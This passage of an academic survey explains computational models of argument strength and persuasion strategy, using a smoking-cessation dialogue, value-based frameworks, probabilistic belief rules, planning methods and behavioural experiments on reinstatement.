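| Against A′ and C only | 1 | 1 | equal |
| Against A′ only | 0 | 1 | A |

In the last row, the defended argument is stronger than the unattacked one, which violates Void Precedence. The student has already used the only available objection to A but could still raise a first one against A′. The length of the game also matters, because an attack that the advisor could always answer may create a defeat point in a one-move game but not in a longer one.

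Attack versus Full Defence is the only principle in Bonzon and colleagues' collection that this measure satisfies without extra conditions when the first step uses the classical semantics. Prakken gives several reasons. Some of the principles contradict one another, so no measure could satisfy them all. Many depend only on the shape of the current graph, while dialectical strength also depends on how the graph could grow. Some assume that all arguments have equally many weak spots, although an argument with two questionable premises offers more targets than an argument with one. Others are based on the number of attackers an argument has, while Prakken counts the places where an attack could succeed.

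Prakken rejects counting attackers on practical grounds, because a measure that counted them would reward people for obstructing a discussion with as many objections as possible, including nonsensical ones. This is a good reason to leave the count out of a standard for fair debate, but it does not show that audiences are unaffected by a large number of objections, and Prakken does not claim that they are.

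The failures also depend partly on the coarse first step. Prakken shows that if this step uses a semantics that satisfies Void Precedence instead of a classical one, the combined measure also satisfies the principle, because a strict difference in current status always decides the comparison.

One positive result is that, under reasonable assumptions, an argument cannot be weaker than a second argument in the same graph if every point where the first can be attacked is also a point where the second can be attacked. This supports the advice to justify a decision as sparsely as possible, which Prakken says many decision-makers already follow, because an unnecessary premise gives the opponent something else to attack.

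The main difficulty is specifying the universal framework, because an advisor rarely knows everything a student might say. Where the language of arguments is unlimited, any open argument may have infinitely many potential attackers. Computation is also an obstacle. A computer can easily check whether an argument is in the grounded extension, but deciding whether some expansion could lower its status is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

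### Strength relative to an audience's values

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at Liverpool, considered disagreements in which neither side can prove the other wrong. He argued that the role of argument in such cases is to persuade, and that an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances. For example, one person wants higher income tax for the sake of equality, and another opposes it because they think enterprise should be rewarded. Each may accept that the other has a point and still keep their own position.

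A value-based framework assigns a value to every argument in a graph, and an audience is a ranking of these values. Under Bench-Capon's rule in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, an attack by X on Y succeeds unless the audience ranks Y's value above X's, so it succeeds if the two values are the same or the audience has no preference between them. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) describes the procedure as deleting the failed attacks and evaluating the remaining graph.

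In the smoking chain, let A promote health and B protect the student's studies. The value of C is less obvious. Yoga could promote health, or it could protect the student's studies by reducing stress. The choice changes the outcome:

| Rebuttal | Audience ranks health above studies | Audience ranks studies above health |
|---|---|---|
| None | A is in | A is out |
| Yoga, as a benefit to health | A is in | A is out |
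| Yoga, as a benefit to studies | A is in | A is in |

The rebuttal is useless as a health argument. The first audience does not need it, because the objection already fails, and for the second audience a reply based on health cannot defeat an objection based on studies. The advisor does better to appeal to the value that the objection protects. This matches Bench-Capon's rules of thumb for extending a dispute, in which a speaker makes an argument acceptable to every audience by attacking its attacker with an argument based on the same value as the attacker.

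A third option is to classify C as a factual argument. Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as free of values and lets them defeat any argument. If "the programme includes free yoga classes, which help against stress" counts as a fact, A is in for both audiences. The verdict thus depends on how the modeller classifies C, and reasonable people could classify it differently.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is in under every ranking, subjectively acceptable if it is in under some, and indefensible if it is in under none. An argument can be objectively acceptable even when people disagree about values. In an example from legal philosophy, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and uses hers. One version of the dispute contains five arguments, each attacking the one before it, with the first attacking the last:

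1. Hal may use another person's property to save his life (life).
2. By taking the insulin, Hal endangers Carla's life (life).
3. Hal must replace the insulin, which removes the danger (property).
4. Hal is too poor to replace it, and nobody should die of poverty (life).
5. Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's (life).

If the audience ranks life first, argument 3 cannot defeat argument 2. Argument 2 is therefore in, 1 is out, 5 is in, 4 is out, and 3 is in because its only attacker is out. If the audience ranks property first, argument 4 cannot defeat argument 3, so 3 is in again. Both audiences must accept that Hal has to replace the insulin. But if Carla were a pharmacist who did not need insulin herself, argument 2 would disappear. Bench-Capon finds in his fuller analysis that the duty to compensate her would then depend on the ranking.

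*Value-based argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) surveys the work that followed. The original rule explains why the same rebuttal can work on one person and fail on another, which neither the h-categoriser nor Dung's semantics can do. But its ranking is all-or-nothing and doesn't measure how much is at stake. An audience that ranks health above studies must dismiss every objection about studies, even if the choice is between a slight gain in health and a failed degree.

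### Belief as probability

The fourth approach describes what a particular person believes. Hadoux and colleagues assign a probability to each possible set of arguments, and the belief in an argument is the total probability of the sets that contain it. If a student's probabilities are 0.5 for {A, B}, 0.3 for {A}, 0.1 for {B} and 0.1 for the empty set, the belief in A is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the belief in B is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

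This student believes both the advice and the objection to it, but a conflict-free set in Dung's theory cannot contain both. A person may also disbelieve an argument that nobody has attacked. Hadoux and colleagues give this as a reason for not using gradual semantics, which normally rank unattacked arguments above attacked ones.

To predict how a dialogue changes belief, they update the belief in each argument separately, in three stages:

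- Initial belief is the belief in an argument when someone first puts it forward.
- Attacked belief equals initial belief unless the person believes at least one attacker above 0.5. In that case, one multiplies the initial belief by (1 − initial belief) for every attacker.
- Reinstated belief is the final value. If the argument has attackers, and the final belief in each of them is at most 0.5, it is attacked belief + k × (1 − attacked belief), where k is the product of (1 − final belief) over all the attackers. Otherwise, it is the same as attacked belief.

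Hadoux and colleagues work through an example with initial beliefs of 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.7 for C, plus a disbelieved fourth argument that they describe as having no effect. Their preprint and the journal version of 2023 contain the same rule and the same results. The results do not follow from the rule:

| Argument | Initial belief | Attacked belief | Final belief as published | Final belief under the stated rule |
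|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.426 | 0.18 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.878 |

The difference begins with B, whose attacker C has a final belief of 0.7. Because this is above 0.5, B does not qualify for reinstatement and should stay at 0.18. The published figure includes the reinstatement anyway, which raises B to 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.426. The higher final belief in this objection reduces the recovery of A to 0.32 + 0.574 × 0.68 = 0.71. With B at 0.18, A recovers to 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.68 = 0.878.

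Hadoux and colleagues intend the reinstated belief to be lower than the initial belief, in line with an experiment in which people's confidence recovered only partly. The published example has this property, but its calculation ignores the condition for reinstatement. The rule as stated raises belief in A from 0.8 to nearly 0.88. Even when the condition is ignored, the final belief in A can exceed the initial one. It would be 0.90 if the initial belief in C were 0.9 instead of 0.7.

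The last term of the formula causes this because it moves belief towards 1, when it is meant to move belief back towards its initial value. As the final belief in the objection approaches 0, belief in A approaches 1, wherever it started. Under the stated rule, a student who believed A at only 0.3 would end at 0.84 just from hearing an objection and its rebuttal. A system that relied on this prediction might therefore provoke objections that it can answer.

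Even a weak objection has this effect. If a student believes A at 0.8 and then hears an objection they believe at only 0.1, the rule raises their belief in A to 0.98. This conflicts with the comment that a disbelieved argument has no effect.

Changing the formula to add k × (initial belief − attacked belief) would fix both problems. A could then never end above its starting point. In the example it would end at 0.71, which matches the published figure only by coincidence. Hadoux and colleagues say that other methods could replace their rule, so the error does not undermine the use of probabilities for belief. But it matters for their persuasion system, which uses the predicted final belief in the persuasion goal to choose what to say.

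### Unanswered, additional and weak arguments

The next table applies the measures to A in four situations. For DF-QuAD and the belief rule, A starts at 0.8, a normal objection at 0.6, a weak objection at 0.1 and the rebuttal at 0.7. The objections and the rebuttal all concern the student's studies.

| Measure | One objection, answered | One objection, unanswered | Two objections, unanswered | One weak objection, unanswered |
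|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Prakken, with grounded semantics | in | out | out | out |
| Values, health first | in | in | in | in |
| Values, studies first | in | out | out | out |
| Belief, rule as stated | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

An unanswered normal objection harms A under every measure except for the audience that puts health first. A second unanswered objection harms A further only under measures that give degrees of strength. In the other rows, A is already rejected or the objections have no effect.

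The measures differ more on a second objection that the advisor does answer, with another rebuttal as good as the first. A falls from 0.67 to 0.50 under the h-categoriser, from 0.66 to 0.54 under DF-QuAD and from 0.88 to 0.71 under the belief rule. In Prakken's measure A stays in, and it becomes more vulnerable only if the student could attack the new rebuttal. In the value-based framework nothing changes. A persuader who follows the numerical measures would therefore prefer that the student never raised the second objection, while one who follows the value-based framework would be indifferent.

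The measures differ in whether they can take an objection's quality into account. The h-categoriser and grounded semantics treat a weak objection like any other unattacked argument, so under grounded semantics an advisor who ignores a silly objection formally loses. DF-QuAD makes a small deduction for a weak objection, which seems the most sensible result in the table, but this depends on someone having scored the objection correctly.

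The advisor might also add a weak argument for joining, such as that the programme gives out free water bottles. Under DF-QuAD, adding this argument as a supporter with a base score of 0.1 raises A from 0.66 to 0.74. It has no effect under the h-categoriser, the value-based framework or the belief rule, because they do not represent support. If the advisor instead adds the water bottles to the main argument as an extra premise, Prakken's measure cannot rate that argument higher and may rate it lower, because the student has one more premise to attack. Of these measures, only Prakken's can count a weak reason against the side that offers it.

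## Choosing which argument to put forward

The rules of a dialogue determine which moves a persuader may make, and the persuader uses a strategy to choose among them. The choice matters because a persuader can rarely use every argument. Hunter (2016) points out in *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change* that successful persuasion depends on selecting a few effective arguments, and that a long dialogue increases the risk that the other person will leave.

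Hunter's version of the smoking example includes a reply to each of the two worries about weight described earlier: a yoga class for the worry about anxiety and weight loss, and a healthy eating course for the worry about weight gain.

### One reply and two possible objections

Suppose the student is reluctant to join the stop-smoking programme but has not explained why, and the advisor has time for only one reply. The numbers in this example are constructed. The advisor thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the student is worried about anxiety and a 0.4 probability that the worry is weight gain. Mentioning yoga persuades an anxious student half the time. Mentioning the eating course persuades a student worried about weight gain nine times out of ten. A reply to the wrong worry never works. The expected success of each choice is:

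- Yoga: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
- Eating course: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The advisor should mention the eating course, even though anxiety is the more likely worry. Yoga is the better choice only if the probability of anxiety is above 0.64.

The advisor could also ask about the worry first. If the student always stayed to answer, the chance of success would be 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. If the student instead leaves with probability r when asked, the chance falls to 0.66 × (1 − r), so asking is better than guessing when r is below about 0.45.

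This calculation needs several estimates about the student, and Hunter matches the main kinds of uncertainty with different models:

| What the persuader is unsure about | Type of model |
|---|---|
| Which arguments and attacks the persuadee knows | a probability for each possible argument graph |
| Which arguments the persuadee believes | a fixed graph with a degree of belief in each argument |
| Which moves the persuadee will make | probabilistic state machines or Markov decision models |
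| Whether the persuadee will leave | Markov models |

### Models of what the other side knows

Much of the research on strategy concerns the first kind of uncertainty. Its usual terms are "proponent" for the persuader, "opponent" for the other side, and "opponent model" for the proponent's assumptions about the opponent.

*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) develops three models of what an opponent knows. The simplest contains one picture of the opponent's knowledge, which can include what the opponent thinks the proponent knows. The second assigns probabilities to several such pictures. The third adds "virtual arguments", which the proponent cannot state but suspects the opponent has. For example, an advisor might suspect that a student objects to yoga without knowing why. The proponent must still specify which arguments a virtual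 argument attacks. In tests, the richer models improved the proponent's performance.

The probabilities can come from experience. *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* (2013) describes how to add arguments to a model of the opponent if they are likely to be related to ones already in it. For example, if students who worry about anxiety have often gone on to mention weight, an advisor can expect the same from the next student with that worry. Computing these likelihoods exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the amount of related information, so the method estimates them by random sampling.

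### When saying more loses

If a proponent is unsure which objection the opponent holds, trying to answer all of them in advance can backfire, because each argument also gives the opponent information. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, use the example of a murder suspect whose identity card was found near the scene. The suspect says that the card was stolen. When the accuser adds that only the suspect was nearby, the suspect claims to have been at a certain facility at the time. The accuser then uses this alibi against the earlier defence, replying that nobody can enter the facility without an identity card, so the card cannot have been stolen. Staying silent would also have been risky, because it would have left the accusation unanswered.

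Black, Coles and Hampson, in *Planning for Persuasion* (2017), give an abstract example with the same feature, which fits the smoking conversation if A, B and C are again the advice to join, the anxiety objection and the yoga reply, and the other arguments are:

- (W) Giving up smoking will make me gain weight.
- (H) A new healthy eating course, which has replaced most of the yoga classes, prevents weight gain.
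- (T) So few yoga classes remain that they won't relieve my stress.

The attacks are T → C → B → A and H → W → A. The student can work out T only after hearing H. In the table, "wins" means that A is in at the end, whatever the student chooses to say. The probabilities come from Black and colleagues.

| Student's objections | Probability | Advisor mentions only yoga | Advisor mentions yoga and the course together | Advisor mentions yoga, then the course only if losing |
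|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety only | 0.4 | wins | can lose | wins |
| Weight gain only | 0.5 | can lose | wins | wins |
| Both | 0.1 | can lose | can lose | can lose |
| Guaranteed chance of success | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An advisor who gives both replies at once tells the anxious student that few yoga classes are left, which that student would not learn if the advisor held back H. No strategy can guarantee a win against a student with both objections, because answering W reveals the shortage, and the shortage defeats the answer to B.

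H is harmful because it leads to an attack on C, which the advisor needs. In Dung's theory, an extra argument is not harmful just because the opponent can defeat it.

But sometimes it helps to say more. In another example from Governatori and colleagues, both sides accept the facts a, d and f, and the proponent wants to establish b. The proponent has two rules: a is a reason for b, and d is a reason for not-c. The opponent also has two: f is a reason for c, and c and d together are a reason for not-b. If the proponent uses only the first rule, the opponent can derive c from f, and then not-b from c and d. If the proponent uses both rules, the second blocks c, so the opponent can't derive not-b.

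In the smoking example, the advisor's 0.9 depends on keeping the anxious student ignorant of a relevant fact, so the formal win is not evidence that the advisor has the better argument.

Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, can be used to look for rules that remove the incentive to hide such facts. Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson applied it to argument graphs in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008). They assumed that all participants submit arguments at once, a judge applies grounded semantics, and each participant wants as many of their own arguments as possible to be accepted. They proved that hiding arguments brings no benefit if no participant has an argument that attacks another of their own, directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. Under this condition, revealing an argument cannot hurt a participant's other arguments.

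The advisor does not meet this condition. Suppose the advisor knows A, C and T, and the student submits B. If the advisor submits all three, the judge accepts T and B and rejects C and A, so only one of the advisor's arguments is accepted. If the advisor hides T, the judge accepts both C and A. Anyone who knows a good objection to their own case is in the same position, so the theorem gives little assurance of honesty where it matters most. The theorem also covers only a single round of submissions. Hadoux and colleagues say this line of work is about manipulation rather than persuasion.

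### Planning for a guaranteed chance of success

Black and colleagues find strategies like the one in the last column of the table with an automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. They translate the dialogue into three types of action:

1. The proponent states an argument.
2. The opponent responds. This single action covers every response available to every possible opponent, including arguments that the opponent can now work out.
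3. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents who have no response that would make the proponent lose.

The planner must find a solution whose total exceeds a target, λ. Each time it finds one, the program raises λ so that the next solution must be better, and stops when no better solution exists. The resulting strategy has the highest guaranteed chance of success among those the planner considers.

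It considers only simple strategies, which Black and colleagues define as fixed sequences of moves in which the proponent makes the next move only when losing. The restriction is necessary because a general strategy must specify what to say after every possible set of earlier arguments. With n arguments there are 2 to the power (n × 2ⁿ⁻¹) general strategies, or about 4.3 billion for four arguments and 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ for eight. There are only 94,586 simple strategies for eight arguments.

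Black and colleagues tested the planner on graphs of up to 13 arguments, including some in which a reply could help against one opponent and hurt against another. On the largest of their "ladder" graphs, with one possible opponent, the planner took about 13 seconds on average, compared with 42 minutes for a program that checked every simple strategy. The average guaranteed chance of success was 0.56 to 0.79 on ladder graphs, but 0.23 to 0.46 on graphs in which the proponent's replies attacked one another in a ring. When opponents could work out up to two new arguments from what they heard, the guaranteed chance fell by 0.13 to 0.19.

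The guarantee is a lower bound, because real opponents may miss their best reply. Suppose students always raise the objections they start with but notice the shortage of yoga classes only half the time. The advisor who mentions both replies at once then succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than the guaranteed 0.5. The advisor who holds back the eating course succeeds with probability 0.95.

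A fixed sequence also cannot adapt to which objection the opponent raises. Tanja Daub proposed a remedy in a thesis abstract in *The Second Summer School on Argumentation*, edited by Gaggl and Thimm (2016). The planner would find the best simple strategy, plan again for the opponents that strategy fails against, and merge the plans into one that responds to what the opponent says. This could help in some cases, but not in the smoking example, where nothing works against a student with both objections.

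Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Governatori and others proved in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2014) that even choosing what to say in a single turn is NP-complete when the players build their arguments from rules. A player with n private arguments has 2ⁿ possible selections, and in the worst case every known method becomes impractically slow as n grows. Black and colleagues cite a result by Michael Maher that finding a strategy that wins whatever the opponent says is PSPACE-complete. Researchers believe such problems are harder still, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every reply, and to every reply to that answer.

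Black and colleagues argue that 13 arguments is a realistic number, since a study of 19 debates on the website Debatepedia found an average of 11 per debate. A persuader who wants to cover what many different people might say needs far more.

### Predicting how the other side will reply

Guarding against every possible reply is overcautious if the persuader has a good idea how people usually respond. In *Optimization of Probabilistic Argumentation With Markov Decision Models*, Hadoux, Beynier and colleagues (2015) assume that the persuader knows the probability of each reply, either from experts or from earlier dialogues.

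A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. Its solution is a policy that specifies an action for each state to maximise the expected total reward. Here the proponent receives a reward for reaching the goal and a small penalty for every other step, so the policy favours short dialogues. The proponent can see what both sides have said but not which other arguments the opponent knows, so Hadoux, Beynier and colleagues use a variant that separates the visible part of the state from the hidden part.

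In their example, the proponent claims that e-sport is a sport. The opponent replies with probability 0.8 that it is not a physical activity, and with probability 0.2 that the International Olympic Committee does not list it. The proponent can answer the first objection by saying either that e-sport demands focus and causes tiredness, or that not all sports are physical. Under the policy, the proponent chooses the second answer, because the opponent could counter the first by pointing out that work is also tiring and isn't a sport. If the opponent then brings up the Olympic committee, the proponent replies that chess is a sport.

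This debate has only eight arguments but about 4.3 billion states, because each side may know any of 256 sets of arguments and the players may have stated any of 65,536 combinations of arguments and attacks. The solver could not finish within half an hour at first, but it took 0.56 seconds once the team removed irrelevant information. Even with these reductions, a test problem with nine arguments exceeded the time limit. Hadoux, Beynier and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the method could handle more than about a dozen arguments.

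One of the reductions also discards any argument that has an unanswerable reply. Discarding such an argument is safe only if the opponent knows the reply and can use it. The argument about tiredness might succeed against someone who would never think of the comparison with work.

Reinforcement learning does not need the probabilities in advance. A program tries different moves, observes the results and adjusts its estimate of each move's value. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg's review of earlier work includes several applications to argumentation, the oldest from 2007. One uses Q-learning, which updates its estimate Q of a move's value as follows:

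new Q = old Q + α × (reward + value of the best next move − old Q)

Here α is the learning rate, and the formula leaves out the usual discount on later rewards. Suppose α is 0.2, the eating course has an estimated value of 0.5, and the dialogue ends after the student's response. If the student agrees, the reward is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.6. If the next student refuses, the reward is 0 and the estimate falls to 0.48.

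The main drawback is the number of dialogues required. An advisor would need to try each reply on roughly 1,000 students to distinguish reliably between the success rates of 0.30 and 0.36 in the first example. A program can practise on simulated people instead, but what it learns may not work on real people.

### Modelling beliefs in a population

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg built a strategy for much larger graphs. Their system argues with users about whether UK universities should continue to charge students £9,000 a year, using a graph of 106 arguments or one of 119, depending on which side the user takes. To work at this scale, it explores only a sample of the possible dialogues and does not guarantee success.

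Users choose their objections from a menu or say that none of them applies. The system must answer every objection in the user's first turn but may leave later ones unanswered. In later turns, it may use at most two arguments that the user could still attack.

The system begins with an estimate of how strongly people believe each argument. A single average would hide disagreement, so Hadoux and colleagues describe the beliefs of a population with beta distributions. A beta distribution gives each belief x between 0 and 1 the density

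f(x) = xᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − x)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is α / (α + β). In this formula α is a parameter that controls the curve's shape, not a learning rate.

Both parameters can be estimated from the mean m and variance v of people's answers:

- α = m × (m(1 − m)/v − 1)
- β = (1 − m) × (m(1 − m)/v − 1)

Hadoux and colleagues give the sample answers 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. These have a mean of 0.617 and a variance of 0.0047, so α is about 30 and β about 19. The resulting beta distribution has a narrow peak around 0.62.

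Opinions on real arguments are often more divided. One argument in the study was that university education is an investment in the whole country's economy, so everyone should contribute to it. To describe people's belief in it, Hadoux and colleagues needed a mixture of two distributions:

0.15 × Beta(0.12, 0.45) + 0.85 × Beta(3.41, 3.38)

The larger component is a broad hump centred on 0.5, and the smaller one is concentrated at the extremes, mostly near 0. The mean of the mixture is 0.46. A reader who saw only the mean would think the public mildly sceptical and miss the minority with very firm views. The team asked 80 people about each argument to fit these mixtures.

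### Scoring concerns

People may believe two arguments equally but care more about one. Hadoux and colleagues therefore label each argument with the concerns it raises or addresses, such as student finances, education or fairness. They asked 110 people to rank these concerns and trained decision trees to predict a new user's preferences from personality, age and other personal details. On average, people ranked education first and government finances last.

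The concern score measures how well the system's replies match these preferences. For each of the system's turns after the opening claim, the calculation has three steps:

1. List the concerns of the replies that the system used, and the concerns that appear only in the replies it could have used instead.
2. For every pair of a used concern and an unused one, find the proportion of people who prefer the unused concern. The average of these proportions is the turn's non-chosen score.
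3. Subtract the non-chosen score from 1.

The concern score of the dialogue is the average result over these turns.

In the worked example, the system first uses replies about concerns C2 and C3 and leaves out replies about C1 and C4. A quarter of people prefer each unused concern to each used one, so the turn scores 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. In its next turn, the system uses a reply about C2 instead of one about C3. The calculation uses 1/4 as the proportion who prefer C3 to C2, so this turn also scores 3/4. The concern score is therefore 0.75.

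This example contains a slip. The listed data give 1/4 as the proportion of people who prefer C2 to C3, not the reverse. If the listed figure is correct and nobody is indifferent, 3/4 of people prefer C3, the last turn scores only 1/4, and the concern score is 0.5.

Another problem with the definition is that it gives a perfect score to a turn that uses every available reply, even though Hadoux and colleagues want to favour replies that focus on a few important concerns. When the system uses every reply, no unused concerns remain, so the non-chosen score is 0. The limit on open arguments restricts this tactic but does not rule it out, because the limit does not apply to the first set of replies or to arguments that the user cannot attack.

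The system combines the score with the predicted belief in the persuasion goal at the end of the dialogue:

reward = concern score × final belief in the goal

A concern score of 0.75 and a final belief of 0.8 give a reward of 0.6. As published, the update rule that produces the final belief can predict a rise in belief merely because someone has heard an objection and its answer.

Because the two parts are multiplied, a low value for either produces a low reward, and the system does not simply maximise predicted belief. A dialogue with a final belief of 0.9 and a concern score of 0.5 earns 0.45, so the system would choose the dialogue that ends at 0.8. This makes sense only if matching people's concerns persuades them in a way that the belief model does not capture.

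### Searching possible dialogues

The possible dialogues form a tree that branches at every choice by the system or the user. The tree for the university graphs is too large to search completely, so the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It repeats four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current point in the dialogue, the program follows promising moves through the part of the tree it has already built.
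2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of that part, it adds the states that could come next, unless the dialogue is over.
3. **Simulation.** It plays out the rest of the dialogue with a simulated user, without adding these later steps to the tree.
4. **Backpropagation.** It calculates the reward and uses it to update the estimated value of the moves that led there.

During selection, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. It uses a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form chooses the move with the highest value of

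average reward + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations so far and n is the number that used this move. Suppose that, after ten simulations, the program has tried yoga seven times with an average reward of 0.6, and the eating course three times with an average of 0.5. Yoga scores 0.6 + 0.81 = 1.41 and the eating course scores 0.5 + 1.24 = 1.74, so the program tries the eating course next. As the number of trials grows, the second term shrinks and the average reward matters more.

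The university system ran 1,000 simulations before each reply, and users waited between half a second and five seconds on average. It then made the move with the highest estimated reward and continued the search from the real user's answer.

These estimates depend on how the simulated user behaves. For each of the system's arguments, the program generates a response in three steps:

1. It draws a belief in each possible objection from the beta mixture for that objection, and keeps the objections with a belief above 0.5.
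2. It ranks these by belief and by how much the user is likely to care about the concerns involved.
3. It picks a random number between zero and the number of objections left, and raises that many, starting from the top of the ranking.

The last step allows for people who don't voice all their objections. Hadoux and colleagues say these assumptions should cover anything real users might do, provided that users choose according to their beliefs and preferences. They argue that enough simulations would therefore, in theory, produce the most robust strategy.

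The search averages over simulated dialogues, so how often each response occurs matters as well as whether it occurs at all. Drawing beliefs separately for each objection ignores that people who believe one objection to fees may be more likely to believe a related one. The random number in the last step is also arbitrary, since a simulated user who believes only one objection stays silent half the time, whether that objection is a passing doubt or the main reason for opposing the system's claim.

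## How people judge attacked and defended arguments

A system that plans a persuasive dialogue has to assume how far an objection lowers a person's belief and how much of that loss a good reply repairs. Several groups of researchers have tested such assumptions by asking people to read short arguments and rate them. Nobody argues with the participants, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of a real dispute but the experiments less realistic.

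### Partial recovery after a rebuttal

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each of them read six sets of three arguments. One set ran roughly as follows:

- (A) The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
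- (B) Alex got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
- (C) The garage was closed today, so Alex did not get a new battery.

B attacks A, and C attacks B, as in the smoking chain. Participants rated A's conclusion three times on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), where 4 meant "as false as true".

| Arguments on the page | Mean rating of A's conclusion |
|---|---|
| A | 5.9 |
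| A and B | 4.0 |
| A, B and C | 5.2 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The objection lowered confidence in A by 1.9 points, and the rebuttal restored 1.2 of them, about 63%. Dung's theory predicts the fall and the rise but not the shortfall, since A is "in" both before the attack and after the defence. Rahwan and colleagues had also thought confidence might end above its starting point, because readers might trust an argument more after seeing an objection fail. Instead, it ended 0.7 points below, which counts against the belief-update rule that Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg published, since that rule can predict a gain.

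Gradual semantics predict a partial recovery, but in the wrong amounts. The h-categoriser restores only a third of the loss in a chain of three arguments. The experiment provides most of the figures needed to test DF-QuAD, because a separate group of 18 people rated the conclusion of B at 5.1 when they saw B alone and at 4.1 when they also saw C. If these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, are used as the strengths of the arguments, the formula predicts that A's rating falls to about 2.6 and recovers to about 3.4. Readers gave the objection less weight and the rebuttal more weight than the formula does.

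B's rating of 4.1 is close to the midpoint of the scale, so on average the rebuttal left people unsure about the objection's conclusion rather than convinced that it was false. This is sensible in the car example, because the closed garage removes the reason for thinking that the battery is new but does not show that the battery is flat. Someone who is still unsure about the battery has some reason to be less sure that the car will halt.

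The original sample of twenty people was small, but a later, larger experiment found the same pattern. *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, 2021) reports three online experiments with 130 volunteers each. One repeated the original procedure with the six old sets of arguments and two new ones, and each person rated four of the eight sets. The 103 people who finished rated A's conclusion 5.61 on average at the start and 5.21 after the attack and the defence. The final rating was almost the same as in Dubai, but the gap between the first and final ratings was smaller, at 0.40 instead of 0.7, because these readers were less confident to begin with. One of the new sets was about animal testing, and its ratings did not differ noticeably from those of the neutral sets.

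### Explanations for the shortfall

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants in such experiments could think of many objections but hold them back for the sake of the task. In their account, when the experimenter raises an objection, some participants stop holding back, and their own doubts affect the rating. Henry Prakken and Michiel de Winter proposed a variant in 2018 in which one attack makes other attacks seem more likely, including some that nobody has mentioned.

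The attack itself may also do lasting damage. A reader who has just endorsed A may feel misled when it is attacked, and a later rebuttal may not undo that. If so, people who see all three arguments together should end up more confident, because the attack doesn't surprise them. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tested this in another of their experiments. The 96 people who finished it gave an average rating of 5.12, not significantly different from the 5.21 given by those who read the arguments one at a time.

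In the remaining experiment, participants first read the background theory: a car halts if its battery is not working, a battery changed the same day works, and nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. The researchers expected that readers who knew from the start how A could fail would rate it lower at first and higher at the end than readers without the theory. The 110 people who finished rated A higher at both points than readers without the theory, and their confidence fell by about as much. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that the preview may have reassured them.

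The experiments count against damage from surprise, but not against the idea that seeing an objection makes people think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on both of these explanations in terms of unspoken objections. But people who saw all the arguments at once still saw an objection, which could just as well have made them think of others. The preview covered only the attacks that were about to appear, not the other reasons why a car might keep going. A direct test of the second idea would ask readers to write down the objections that occur to them before and after they see B.

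The experiments did not test the order of presentation, because A came first and C last even when all three arguments appeared together. Readers may hold on to what they learn earlier, which would give the objection an advantage over its rebuttal. The task may also have been harder when all the arguments appeared at once, since 26% of participants dropped out of that experiment, compared with 21% and 15% in the others. People who find a task hard may choose ratings near the middle, which could have hidden a benefit of seeing everything together.

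Readers may also have had a different graph in mind. A starts from the premise that the battery is not working, and B concludes that it is. The experimenters drew one arrow, from B to A, but a reader could just as well think that A and B contradict each other, and that B and C do too. Under grounded semantics, all three arguments would then be undecided, and a lower rating for A would fit the theory. According to Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues, a 2018 experiment by Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume found that some people do read these examples this way. This explanation requires no hidden objections, and it would also account for the neutral rating of B. If it is right, readers' ratings of A still recovered only partially, but that does not conflict with Dung's theory.

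### When the defenders contradict each other

Grounded and preferred semantics agree on a simple chain, so Rahwan and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 47 people, to tell them apart. One group read chains like the one about the car. The other group read sets of four arguments, such as:

- (A) Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying.
- (B) Cody is a bird, so Cody flies.
- (C) Cody is a rabbit, so Cody is not a bird.
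- (D) Cody is a cat, so Cody is not a bird.

C and D both attack B, and they attack each other because Cody cannot be both a rabbit and a cat. Under grounded semantics, nothing is accepted. Preferred semantics gives two extensions, {A, C} and {A, D}, and A belongs to both. Specialists call this floating reinstatement, because C defends A in one extension and D defends it in the other.

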